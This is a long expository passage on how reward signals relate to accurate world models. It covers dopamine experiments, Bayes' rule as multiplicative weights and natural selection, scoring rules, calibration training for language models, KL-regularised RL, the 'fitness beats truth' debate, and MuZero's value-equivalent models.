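In *States versus Rewards* (2010), Gläscher, Daw and colleagues looked for the two kinds of learning in people by scanning the brains of 18 volunteers. The volunteers made two choices in a row, each of which led to one of two pictures with probability 0.7 or 0.3. The first session had 80 trials with no rewards, and the computer dictated every choice, so the volunteers could learn only which pictures tended to follow which choices. The researchers then explained what the final pictures were worth and let the volunteers choose freely. Most chose well from the beginning, before rewards could have trained them.

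The researchers modelled this learning with a *state prediction error*. If T is the estimated probability of the picture that appeared, the error is

δ_state = 1 − T(s, a, s′)

A picture that the volunteer expected with probability 0.7 produces an error of 0.3, and one expected with probability 0.3 produces an error of 0.7. The learner raises T by a fraction of the error and lowers the probabilities of the alternatives. The formula doesn't include reward. The *reward prediction error*, like the critic's δ, measures whether things went better or worse than expected.

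Activity in parts of the parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex correlated with the state error, while activity in the ventral striatum, which receives a large supply of dopamine, correlated with the reward error. This is good evidence that the brain tracks both errors, but weaker evidence that these regions do the learning, since a scan can show that activity accompanies an error without showing what the activity causes.

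In *Dopamine Transients Are Sufficient and Necessary for Acquisition of Model-Based Associations* (2017), Sharpe and colleagues tested in rats whether dopamine trains only actions or also trains the world model. The rats first learned that a cue, A, came before another cue, X. Then A and a new cue, C, appeared together before X. Rats normally learn little about C in this situation, because A already makes X expected. For some rats, the researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons when X began. No food was involved at this stage.

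Later the rats learned that X meant food. When C appeared again, the rats whose dopamine neurons had been activated when X appeared went looking for food, although C had never preceded food. They had apparently learned that C leads to X and combined this with their knowledge that X meant food. In another experiment, suppressing the same neurons between two neutral cues prevented rats from learning the link between them.

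*Dopamine Transients Do Not Act as Model-Free Prediction Errors during Associative Learning* (Sharpe et al., 2020) tested whether the artificial burst had simply made the earlier cue valuable. In three experiments, the rats connected the cue with whatever came next, whether food or another neutral cue, but the burst did not make the cue itself valuable. Takahashi and colleagues had also found in 2017 that dopamine neurons respond when a rat receives an equally valued drink with an unexpected flavour, which should not happen if the neurons signal only reward.

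These results are evidence against assigning one chemical to each kind of learning, but they don't imply that the rats' beliefs shift towards what is pleasant. In the 2017 experiment, the dopamine burst determined whether the rats learned about C, but what they learned, that X follows it, came from the events themselves. The burst acted more like the adjustable learning rate in the comment on Demski's essay than like the signal that blinded Ned. The researchers still disagree about how much of dopamine's ordinary activity this explains, since most of the evidence that it signals errors about reward also stands.

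## When selection by payoff produces accurate beliefs

Reward can safely shape an agent's beliefs if it measures how well they predicted. Ned's fright measured only how unpleasant his morning was, so learning from it taught him not to see spiders. If his guesses had been rewarded more for giving a higher probability to what was really there, learning from reward would have improved his perception. With one particular payoff, strengthening the guesses that were rewarded most is exactly Bayes' rule.

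### From payoffs to Bayes' rule

Suppose a learner gives each hypothesis i a weight w_i, and the weights sum to 1. After each event, hypothesis i earns a payoff u_i, and the learner multiplies its weight by the exponential of that payoff:

w_i ← w_i · exp(u_i) / Σ_j w_j · exp(u_j)

This rule is called multiplicative weights. It uses reward as an objective, since a hypothesis gains weight by earning more than the others, whatever the payoff is for. Now let the payoff be the logarithm of p_i(e), the probability that hypothesis i gave to the event e that occurred. The exponential cancels the logarithm:

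w_i ← w_i · p_i(e) / Σ_j w_j · p_j(e)

This is Bayes' rule. After the walker's bad walk, "danger" has a payoff of ln 0.9, or −0.11, and "safe" has a payoff of ln 0.1, or −2.30. Their weights of 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.79 and 0.21, as before. Both payoffs are negative, but only their difference affects the new weights, because a constant added to every payoff cancels out.

The scale of the payoffs does matter. If the learner halves them, it treats each walk as half an observation, so the probability of danger rises only to 0.56.

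### Natural selection as inference

Biologists use the same formula for natural selection. If x_i is the share of type i in a population and f_i is its fitness, the average number of descendants per individual, the share in the next generation is

x_i′ = x_i · f_i / f̄

where f̄ is the average fitness of the population. This is the discrete replicator equation. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, independently pointed out that it has the form of Bayes' rule. The population shares correspond to the prior, fitness to the likelihood, and average fitness to the total probability of the evidence.

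The match is formal, and a population can fit it without storing any knowledge. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents with fixed habits, only a tenth of the walkers survived, which cut their share from half to 9 per cent. A hypothesis that started with a probability of half would fall to the same 9 per cent if it had a likelihood of 0.1 and its only rival had a likelihood of 1. But a habit of walking doesn't assign a probability to anything, so its survival rate can't measure how well it predicted.

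Fitness can measure predictive accuracy in special cases. Suppose some plants make two kinds of seed, one that survives only wet years and one that survives only dry years. A lineage with 80 per cent wet-year seeds keeps 80 per cent of its seeds in a wet year and 20 per cent in a dry one, so its fitness is proportional to the probability that an 80 per cent forecast of a wet year would have assigned to the weather that occurred. Over many years, selection favours the lineage whose mixture is closest to the true frequency of wet years. This match breaks with a small change to the example. If 60 per cent of years are wet and half of the wet-year seeds also survive dry years, the lineage that makes only wet-year seeds outgrows all the others, even though its mixture corresponds to a forecast that every year will be wet.

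Harper notes that the replicator equation is more general than Bayes' rule, because the fitness of a type may depend on how common the other types are. The likelihood of a hypothesis doesn't depend on how many people believe its rivals. Suppose people reward each other for agreeing, so that an opinion's payoff equals the share of the population that holds it. An opinion held by 60 per cent rises to 69 per cent in one round and 84 per cent in the next, whether or not it is true.

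The correspondence covers selection but not mutation, so a type missing from the population stays missing, like a hypothesis with a prior of zero. Shalizi showed that when every hypothesis is false, the posterior still concentrates, under certain conditions, on the hypotheses whose predictions are closest to the truth. In one example, a source emits 0s and 1s, and the 1s between two 0s always come in even numbers, so the sequence 010 never occurs. Every hypothesis assigns some probability to every continuation. The learner's predictions still converge on the true probabilities, but its posterior always treats 010 as possible. Payoffs for prediction can therefore produce accurate forecasts from hypotheses that are wrong about how the world works.

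### Two bettors

Betting also links payoffs to probabilities. Ann thinks a coin will land heads with probability 0.8, and Bob thinks 0.5. Each starts with 1 unit of money and bets all of it, splitting it between heads and tails in proportion to their own probabilities. A bookmaker pays even odds, so money on the winning side doubles and the rest is lost.

If the coin lands heads, Ann has 1.6 units and Bob has 1. Her share of their combined wealth is 1.6/2.6, or 0.615, and his is 0.385. An observer who had started out thinking that Ann and Bob were equally likely to be right would now give Ann a probability of

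0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.615

The wealth shares are exactly the posterior, although neither bettor has changed their mind.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved that this also holds without a bookmaker, when people bet against each other at a price that balances the two sides. Their bettors follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. The market price is then the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by wealth. Ann and Bob's market starts at a price of 0.65. Ann stakes 43 per cent of her money on heads and Bob stakes 23 per cent of his on tails. If the coin lands heads, their shares are again 0.615 and 0.385, and the price for the next toss is 0.685.

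In a simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave 100 bettors equal wealth and fixed probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. After 10 successes in 15 rounds, most of the wealth belonged to bettors whose probabilities were near two thirds, and its distribution almost exactly matched the posterior of a Bayesian who had started with a uniform prior. The researchers also proved a bound that holds even if no bettor's probability is correct. If the penalty in each round is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, the market's total penalty never exceeds any bettor's by more than ln(1/w), where w is that bettor's starting share of wealth. For Ann and Bob, this bound is 0.69, however long they play and even if an adversary controls the coin.

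These results depend on how much people stake. Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.8 and Cat, who knows this, puts all her money on heads every time. After ten tosses she has an 89 per cent chance of being broke and otherwise holds 1,024 units, so her average wealth is about 110 units, compared with 22 for Ann. REINFORCE, which raises average reward, would train a bettor to stake like Cat if the reward were final wealth, and like Ann if it were the logarithm of final wealth. Selection over a long series of bets also favours Ann, because wealth multiplies from one bet to the next and a single loss ruins Cat. It eliminates Cat just as it would a bettor who was certain of heads, although her belief is as accurate as Ann's.

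### Paying forecasters

A forecaster who states a probability faces a similar problem if the payment rewards exaggeration. Suppose someone states a probability q of heads and receives q if the coin lands heads and 1 − q if it lands tails. If the forecaster really believes in a probability p, the expected payment is

p · q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) · q

The expected payoff is linear in the report q, so the best report is 1 when the belief p is above one half and 0 when p is below it. The report makes no difference only when p is exactly one half. Someone who believes 0.7 expects a payoff of 0.58 for reporting 0.7 and 0.70 for reporting 1.

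Selection with this payoff would favour the same exaggeration. Suppose heads comes up 70 per cent of the time and a learner uses these payments in the multiplicative-weights rule. A hypothesis that always assigns heads a probability of 1 then gains on one that assigns 0.7 by an average of 0.12 per toss. After 50 tosses, the odds are typically about 400 to 1 in its favour. With the logarithmic payoff, the first tails would have eliminated the hypothesis that assigns heads a probability of 1.

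A proper scoring rule is a payment whose expected value is highest when the stated probability is the one the speaker holds. The logarithm is one example. Another is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and reporting their actual belief makes the first term zero. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a loss of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1.

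A proper score rewards honest forecasts, but updating on it doesn't always reproduce Bayes' rule. If a learner weights Ann and Bob by the exponentials of their negative Brier penalties, Ann's share after heads is 0.55, compared with 0.615 under Bayes' rule. If the true probability of heads is 0.8, her share still approaches 1, but more slowly. Shalizi remarks that most of the results about Bayesian learning carry over to other penalties if the average penalty per step converges. The learner then ends up with whichever hypotheses have the lowest long-run penalty, so the result depends on which penalty is used.

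### Right-or-wrong grading of language models

Developers often train language models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. This reward depends on accuracy but not on the model's stated confidence. A model that gives its best answer a 30 per cent chance of being right loses nothing by presenting it as certain, but loses 0.3 on average by saying it doesn't know.

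Kalai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this incentive to guess exists however little information a model has. They define a binary grader as one that gives 0 to every admission of uncertainty and 1 to at least one other response. The model may be unable to identify that response, but there are finitely many possible responses, and their chances of earning a 1 must add up to at least 1. With 1,000 responses, at least one has a chance of 1 in 1,000 or better, so choosing it has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty, which always scores 0.

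The tests that researchers use to compare models create the same incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. Human judges may add another bias, because they often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones. A reward model trained on their preferences may then score answers higher for sounding confident.

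An obvious change is to give partial credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *a*, a model maximizes its expected score by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds *a*. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate values of *a* considerably reduced wrong answers without severely damaging performance, especially in larger models.

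*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) went further and gave abstentions the same reward as correct answers. Before training, the model Qwen3-8B rarely abstained, even on questions it got wrong.

| Test | Abstentions after training | Accuracy on attempted questions, before | Accuracy on attempted questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 55.2% | 22.3% | 40.2% |
| GPQA | 27.5% | 49.4% | 60.9% |

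The model abstained mostly on questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly. This is surprisingly good, because it could have earned the maximum reward by abstaining every time, so something other than the reward must have kept it answering.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Abstention offers only two levels of confidence. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked models to state a numerical confidence with each answer. Their method, RLCR, adds a Brier penalty to the usual reward. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

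y − (c − y)²

Suppose the chosen answer has probability p of being right. By the argument for the Brier score, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Choosing a less likely answer would lower the expected reward, even if it improved the confidence score.

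The logarithmic score, which reproduced Bayes' rule exactly, would fail here if it had the same weight. A model whose best answer had a 20 per cent chance of being right would on average earn 0.2 for correctness and lose 0.50 on the logarithmic score, for a total of −0.30. It could instead get 0 by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. This differs from the betting example, where nobody could choose how the coin landed, because the model chooses the answer on which it is scored.

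A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the answers given with 70 per cent confidence are correct. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning worsened calibration and that RLCR improved it substantially, with little or no loss of accuracy. Calibration also improved on kinds of questions outside the training data. RLCR did better than separate classifiers trained afterwards to judge how likely each answer was to be right. *RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the same combined reward and uses the model's reasoning to improve calibration further. Both methods require known correct answers during training. Better stated confidence may also reflect a change in the model's output rather than in its beliefs.

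### Rewarding a world model for its predictions

The same approach can train a world model directly. *RLVR-World* (2025) starts with a model that has already learned to predict an environment. Given a state and an action, the model generates several predictions of the next state, and each prediction receives a reward based on how closely it matches the state that followed. The match might be measured by accuracy for text and by the difference between the predicted and real images for video. A reinforcement-learning rule then makes the better predictions more likely.

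This is a world model trained to raise reward, but it avoids Ned's problem because the reward depends on accuracy. However, the reward scores single predictions rather than probabilities. Suppose 80 per cent of bridge crossings end in the village and 20 per cent end in the river. If an exact match earns 1 and anything else earns 0, predicting "village" earns 0.8 on average and predicting "river" earns 0.2, so training pushes the model towards predicting "village" every time. A model that learned by counting would have kept the 80 per cent estimate. With a squared-error reward, if an object is equally likely to be at position 0 or position 10, predicting 5 earns the most on average, even though the object will never be there.

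These rewards may be right for a user who wants one good prediction. But they are a poor choice for an agent that uses its model to weigh risks, because the small chance of landing in the river may be the main reason not to cross.

### Staying close to the original model

Developers often add a penalty to reward training to keep a model from changing too much. Let π₀ be the original model's probabilities for its possible outputs x, and π the trained model's. The aim is to maximise

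E_π[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀, and is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over outputs drawn from π. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible π is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of it. Rearranging the formula gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the whole objective into

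β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is constant, and the divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*.

The solution is the multiplicative-weights rule with payoffs of r/β. If the original model gives two outputs probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and their rewards are 1 and 0, training with β = 1 raises the first output's probability to 0.54. With β = 0.5 it rises to 0.76, and with β = 0.1 it rises to almost 1.

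*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) interprets the original model as the prior and π* as the posterior. The evidence is the imagined event that the output is optimal, with likelihood proportional to exp(r/β). *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the reward as specifying the logarithm of the likelihood, so that a heavy penalty gives a modest update and a light penalty gives an update as if the evidence were nearly beyond doubt.

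The mathematics is correct, but it would work for any reward with an upper limit. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward puts exp(r/β) between 0 and 1, so it looks like a probability. Suppose a model gives "the path is safe" a probability of 0.7 and "the path is dangerous" 0.3, and users give the reassuring answer a reward of 1 because they like it, and the other answer 0. With β = 0.5, the probability of "safe" rises to 0.95, although no one has checked the path. The model has in effect updated on the fact that its answer pleased users, which is sound inference about what people like to hear but wishful thinking about whether the path is safe.

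For exp(r/β) to be a likelihood in the ordinary sense, the outputs must be rival claims about the world, and r/β must equal, up to a constant, the logarithm of the probability that each claim gave to something that happened. Suppose "danger" gives a bad walk a probability of 0.9 and "safe" gives it 0.1. After a bad walk, rewards of ln 0.9 for "danger" and ln 0.1 for "safe" meet this condition when β is 1. The ratio r/β must also reflect the amount of evidence. A Bayesian who has been on ten walks adds up ten logarithms. If developers instead average the reward over the ten walks and leave β at 1, the trained model will be about as uncertain as after one walk. To match the Bayesian, they would have to reduce β to 0.1.

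In practice, training may stop well short of π*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance, and that PPO, a common training algorithm, already limits the size of each step.

The formula may also explain why Qwen3-8B abstains selectively. If correct answers and abstentions earn the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 60 per cent of the time, gets it wrong 35 per cent of the time and abstains 5 per cent of the time. With a small β, the wrong answers almost disappear and the model abstains 8 per cent of the time. If it also starts out abstaining 5 per cent of the time on a hard question, but answers correctly only 2 per cent of the time, its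 abstention rate rises to 71 per cent. A penalty of this kind, or early stopping, would therefore make the model abstain mainly on questions it used to get wrong.

### Does fitness beat truth?

Evolution doesn't reward animals for calibrated forecasts. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2021), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, argue that natural selection therefore works against accurate perception. Donald Hoffman, a coauthor, has long argued that perception is like a computer desktop, whose icons are useful but don't resemble the circuits behind them.

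Their theorem compares two strategies for choosing between territories or foods. An organism has access only to a sensation, x, and not to the state of the world, w, that produced it. It knows the prior probability of each state, how states produce sensations, and the fitness f(w) that each state brings. The "Truth" strategy finds the most probable state for each sensation, looks up the fitness of that state, and chooses the sensation with the highest fitness. The "Fitness-only" strategy averages fitness over all the states that could have produced each sensation, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and chooses the sensation with the highest average.

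In their example there are three foods and two sensations.

| Food | Prior | Chance of sensation 1 | Chance of sensation 2 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Sensation 1 most probably comes from food B and sensation 2 from food C. The Truth strategy therefore compares B's fitness value of 4 with C's 3 and chooses sensation 1, which has an average fitness of 5. The Fitness-only strategy also accounts for the one-in-five chance that sensation 2 comes from the very nutritious food A, so it chooses sensation 2, which has an average fitness of 6.6.

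Fitness-only can never choose a worse first option than Truth, because it maximises average fitness by definition. According to the theorem, if fitness functions and priors are drawn from all possible ones, the probability that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of sensations. This lower bound is one third for 4 sensations and 98 per cent for 100.

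Fitness-only may fail to dominate when both strategies prefer the same sensation. The bound depends on a doubtful estimate of how often this happens, because the proof treats all possible pairs of choices as equally likely. Both strategies calculate their choices from the same posterior and the same fitness function, so they should agree more often than they would by chance. They would always agree if each sensation came from only one state.

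A deeper problem is that both strategies start from the same accurate posterior. Truth keeps only the most probable state, while Fitness-only uses the whole posterior. The theorem therefore shows that acting on a single best guess is worse than weighing all the possibilities, not that accurate beliefs are a disadvantage. Prakash and colleagues would reply that they used Bayesian inference about the world only to compare the strategies on equal terms, and don't believe perception works that way. An organism could indeed evolve to store only the numbers 5 and 6.6 and have no beliefs about food.

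### Perception for more than one purpose

The desktop view has more support from simulations in which organisms have only a few sensations. *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (Martínez, 2019) reconstructs the basic case. A banana's colour runs from 0 (green) through yellow to 1 (black), and the fruit is most nutritious in the middle. An eye can send one of four signals, and the animal takes the banana with the highest-ranked signal. If the signals have to follow the order of the colours, the best arrangement earns an average payoff of 0.48. If the eye can use one signal for the best bananas and another for those that are slightly too green or slightly too black, it earns 0.67, but the animal can't tell from the signal whether a mediocre banana is unripe or overripe.

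Martínez objects that this animal gets everything it needs from one cue, which leads directly to one kind of action. Real animals usually combine information from several senses and from memory, and what is useful depends on the combination. In a model based on the choices of bark beetles, Martínez gives the animal two possible responses, each of which is best in a different context. The part that senses the cue gets no information about the context, so it can't identify the useful response. The animal does best when this part passes on the cue itself and a later stage selects the response.

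In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) tested a similar idea by simulating evolution. Each of 1,000 agents saw 11 quantities of a resource as either red or green, according to an inherited scheme. In each generation, the agents made 100 choices and then reproduced in proportion to their total payoff, with occasional mutations. An agent always knew the current task's payoffs and could choose red for one task and green for another, but its colour scheme stayed the same. The researchers called a scheme veridical if it respected the order of the quantities, so that every red quantity was smaller than every green one or the reverse.

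For each number of tasks, 1,000 simulations ran for 1,500 generations. A veridical scheme became the most common in only 8 per cent of simulations with one task, 12 per cent with five, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. The variety of the tasks mattered more than their number. With just two tasks that rewarded very different quantities, veridical schemes became the most common in every simulation, and with two moderately different tasks they did so in 91 per cent. The starting populations were about 99 per cent non-veridical, so chance contributed little to the success of veridical schemes.

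"Veridical" is a modest standard here, since a scheme can meet it by only separating large quantities from small ones. The result also requires that similar quantities have similar payoffs and that perception doesn't change with the task. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists dispute the second condition. They add that an animal with more dimensions of perception than tasks could devote one dimension to each task. They also say the desktop view may be right about an animal with very few goals, such as a dung beetle.

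Prakash and colleagues argue that their theorem holds even when fitness changes, because at any moment both strategies face the same fitness function. But to adapt, Fitness-only must recalculate its averages, which requires the posterior. Suppose food A loses all its value. An organism that kept the probabilities of the three foods given each sensation can immediately calculate that sensation 1 is now worth 3.5 and sensation 2 only 2.6, and switch to sensation 1. An organism that kept only the averages, 5 and 6.6, will go on choosing sensation 2 until hunger or natural selection corrects it.

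## Models that are fitted only to reward and value

Several successful game-playing programs, like the organism that stored only average payoffs, keep only what they need to choose actions. Their model is trained to predict how much reward will follow from their actions, but not to predict what they will see.

### Different transitions, equal updates

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Their models consist of estimated rewards r̃ and estimated transition probabilities p̃. Given a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, let T̃_π v be the Bellman update computed with these estimates, and T_π v the same update computed with the true rewards and probabilities. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions F, if

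T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in F

An agent that needs only these updates can use the model in place of the environment, whatever else the model gets wrong.

A model fitted only to reward and value can give the correct update while getting the transitions wrong. Suppose an action brings no immediate reward and leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the true update is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10) = 4.5. A model in which the action always leads to a third state, worth 5, gives the same update, since 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. This model is wrong about every transition, because the action never leads to the third state. A learner that fitted its model by maximum likelihood would reject it after a single step, because it gives probability 0 to the transition that occurred.

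Training lowers predictions that are too high and raises those that are too low, so this is not wishful thinking. For example, if the model predicted a state worth 8, its update would be 7.2, and training would bring that down to 4.5. Reward serves as evidence here, but it can correct the model only about value, because that is all the model has to account for.

The model causes problems when the agent gets a new goal. Suppose the agent now only has to reach the state worth 10. The action reaches that state with probability 0.5, but the model gives this probability as 0. If another action reaches the state with probability 0.2, an agent that plans with an otherwise correct model will choose that action and succeed 20 per cent of the time instead of 50. In terms of the definition, the new goal adds a second function to F, with the value 1 at that state and 0 elsewhere, and the model isn't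 equivalent for that function.

### How the set of equivalent models shrinks

In the example, every model that gives the right update for the original values assigns the same probability q to the state worth 0 and the state worth 10, and the remaining 1 − 2q to the state worth 5. Any q from 0 to 0.5 gives the right update. Adding the new goal fixes q at 0.5, the true probability.

Grimm and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Adding a policy or a function can only remove models from the equivalent set, and it never removes the true one. With finitely many states and actions, the set eventually contains nothing else. A small number of policies is enough, one for each action, provided that each policy always takes its action. The functions have to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and there have to be as many of them as there are states.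 (Two were enough for three states in the example because probabilities must also sum to 1.)

With 100 states and 4 actions, for instance, a model has 39,600 free probabilities. For m suitably independent policies and k independent functions, the researchers' upper limit on the number still free is

|S| · ( |S| · |A| − m · k )

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. If the policies cover all four actions, each new function lowers this limit by 400, and the hundredth brings it to zero.

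The theorem is reassuring, but an agent that reached this point would have saved nothing by ignoring what it didn't need. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore dropped the requirement that updates match for arbitrary functions. A properly value-equivalent model only has to give each policy the value function that the policy has in the environment:

ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π

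Even when Π contains every possible policy, many models may satisfy this condition. They can differ in any detail that never affects value, such as the background of an image. Grimm and colleagues proved that the best policy in any of these models is also the best policy in the environment, and that the condition only needs to hold for deterministic policies.

The model that always predicts the state worth 5 can pass even this test, because it gives the correct value for every policy if the agent's choices don't affect the values of the three states. An agent can therefore plan flawlessly with a model that is completely wrong about what an action does. But the guarantee covers every policy only under one set of rewards. A new goal changes the rewards, and therefore the value functions that the model has to match.

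Practical agents often use models that only have to match the value function of their current policy. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the model's transitions then depend on the policy. Suppose the agent learns to act better in the state worth 0, and that state's value rises to 6. The two real outcomes are now worth 8 on average, but the model still predicts 5. The model is now wrong even though the environment hasn't changed. Correct transition probabilities would not have needed revision.

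### How MuZero works

MuZero is the best-known agent of this kind. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, needed the rules of the game to search through possible moves. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) present in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, learns a substitute for the rules.

1. *Encoding.* A neural network turns the recent observations, such as the Go board or the Atari screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
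2. *Dynamics.* A second network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and a new hidden state. The agent can apply it repeatedly to imagine a sequence of actions.
3. *Prediction.* A third network takes any hidden state and outputs a value and a policy.
4. *Search.* The agent explores a tree of imagined actions, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. At each branch, it favours actions that have led to high values so far, plus a bonus for actions that the policy network considers likely and the search has rarely tried. It then picks a real action, usually one that the search has visited often.
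5. *Training.* The agent takes a stretch of recorded play and runs the model for five steps along the actions that it actually took. It then adjusts all three networks together to reduce the prediction errors.

The quantity that training reduces is

Σ_k [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + c · ‖θ‖²

where k counts the imagined steps and the last term keeps the networks' parameters θ small. The reward target is the reward that the agent received. The value target is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what follows. The policy target is the share of visits that the search gave to each action. No term measures whether the model could reconstruct the screen or the board, and none compares a hidden state with the true state of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the agent as free to invent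 whatever internal rules lead to the most accurate planning.

MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength at Go and beat the previous best Atari program, which had no model, in 42 of 57 games. In Go, the learned model worked as well as the actual rules even when the search ran for 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. In Atari, longer searches helped much less, and performance stopped improving at about 100 simulations.

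MuZero's dynamics network is deterministic, so the same hidden state and action always lead to the same new hidden state. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes et al., 2022) explains that such a model handles randomness by predicting the average reward and value that follow a sequence of actions.

Those averages come from the agent's own play, so they can be misleading. Suppose someone tosses a coin in plain view and the player earns a reward of 1 for calling it correctly. A competent player always wins, so in the recorded games every call of "heads" earns 1, and so does every call of "tails". A model that starts from the position before the toss learns to predict a reward of 1 for either call. That is accurate for a player who looks at the coin, but a player who always calls heads would average only 0.5.

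### What MuZero's model gets right

Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training error also reduces an upper limit on how far its model is from proper value equivalence, but this doesn't guarantee that the model gets close. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured how close it gets. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. None of the three games involved chance, so the problem with the coin could not arise.

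They first compared the model's predictions with the rewards that the agent's own policy earned. The errors were close to zero over one or two steps but grew steadily as the model predicted further ahead, up to 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced their training data.

The models were less accurate about unfamiliar behaviour. He and colleagues evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other games. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy at another stage. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models badly misjudged the better policies that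 came later. This limits planning, because a search can't find a good policy if the model doesn't predict that it will do well.

The last experiments tested planning directly. To isolate the model's contribution, the researchers replaced the value network's estimates with the results of random play inside the model. They then ran the search with and without guidance from the policy network.

| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
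|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model, no guidance | Some success, far below search with the true rules | Complete failure | Complete failure |
| Learned model, guided by the policy network | Better than the policy network alone | Better than the policy network alone | No better than the policy network alone |

Even when the policy network guided the search, planning with the learned model improved on that network much less than planning with the true rules did in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The policy network usually saves time by pointing the search towards promising moves, but He and colleagues found that in Cart Pole it also kept the search closer to the agent's usual behaviour, where the model made smaller errors. They speculate that MuZero's success may come more from the better internal representation of values and policies it gains by learning the model than from planning its way to better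 policies.

This result may differ from the one in Go, where the learned model matched the true rules, because the Go searches kept both the policy network and the value network, and so had the guidance that He and colleagues removed. The newer agents were also small. In Cart Pole, the hidden state was only eight numbers. The study is better evidence that such models fail on unfamiliar behaviour than of how badly a large one would fail.

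An agent can sometimes detect that its model is unreliable. Filos and colleagues compare the value an agent assigns to a state with estimates it gets by running its model for one step, two steps and so on, then adding the value of the last imagined state to the rewards predicted along the way. If the model and the value function were both perfect, these estimates would agree. In a small grid world where the researchers left one corner out of the training data, the estimates disagreed most around that corner. But this check can't reveal an error like the one in the example of the state worth 5, because that error leaves the estimates in perfect agreement.

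### How reward shapes a model that only predicts observations

A designer might avoid these problems by training the model only to predict what the agent will observe. Reward would then not be part of the model's training error, but it would still affect what the model learned, because the agent's policy determines which data the agent collects.

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) showed this with a cart that had to balance a pole at the centre of a track. As the agent improved, it spent nearly all its time near the centre. The researchers then kept the model and asked the planner to balance the pole at other positions. The planner did well near the centre, but worse as the target moved further from the positions in the data. Reward was never a training signal for the model, but the model was most accurate in the places where seeking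 reward had taken the agent.

Limited capacity has a similar effect. A model that can't represent everything has to make errors somewhere, and maximum likelihood puts the most weight on whatever occurs most often. In another experiment, Lambert and colleagues added up to 20,000 irrelevant transitions to the cart's training data, and the agent learned its task more slowly.

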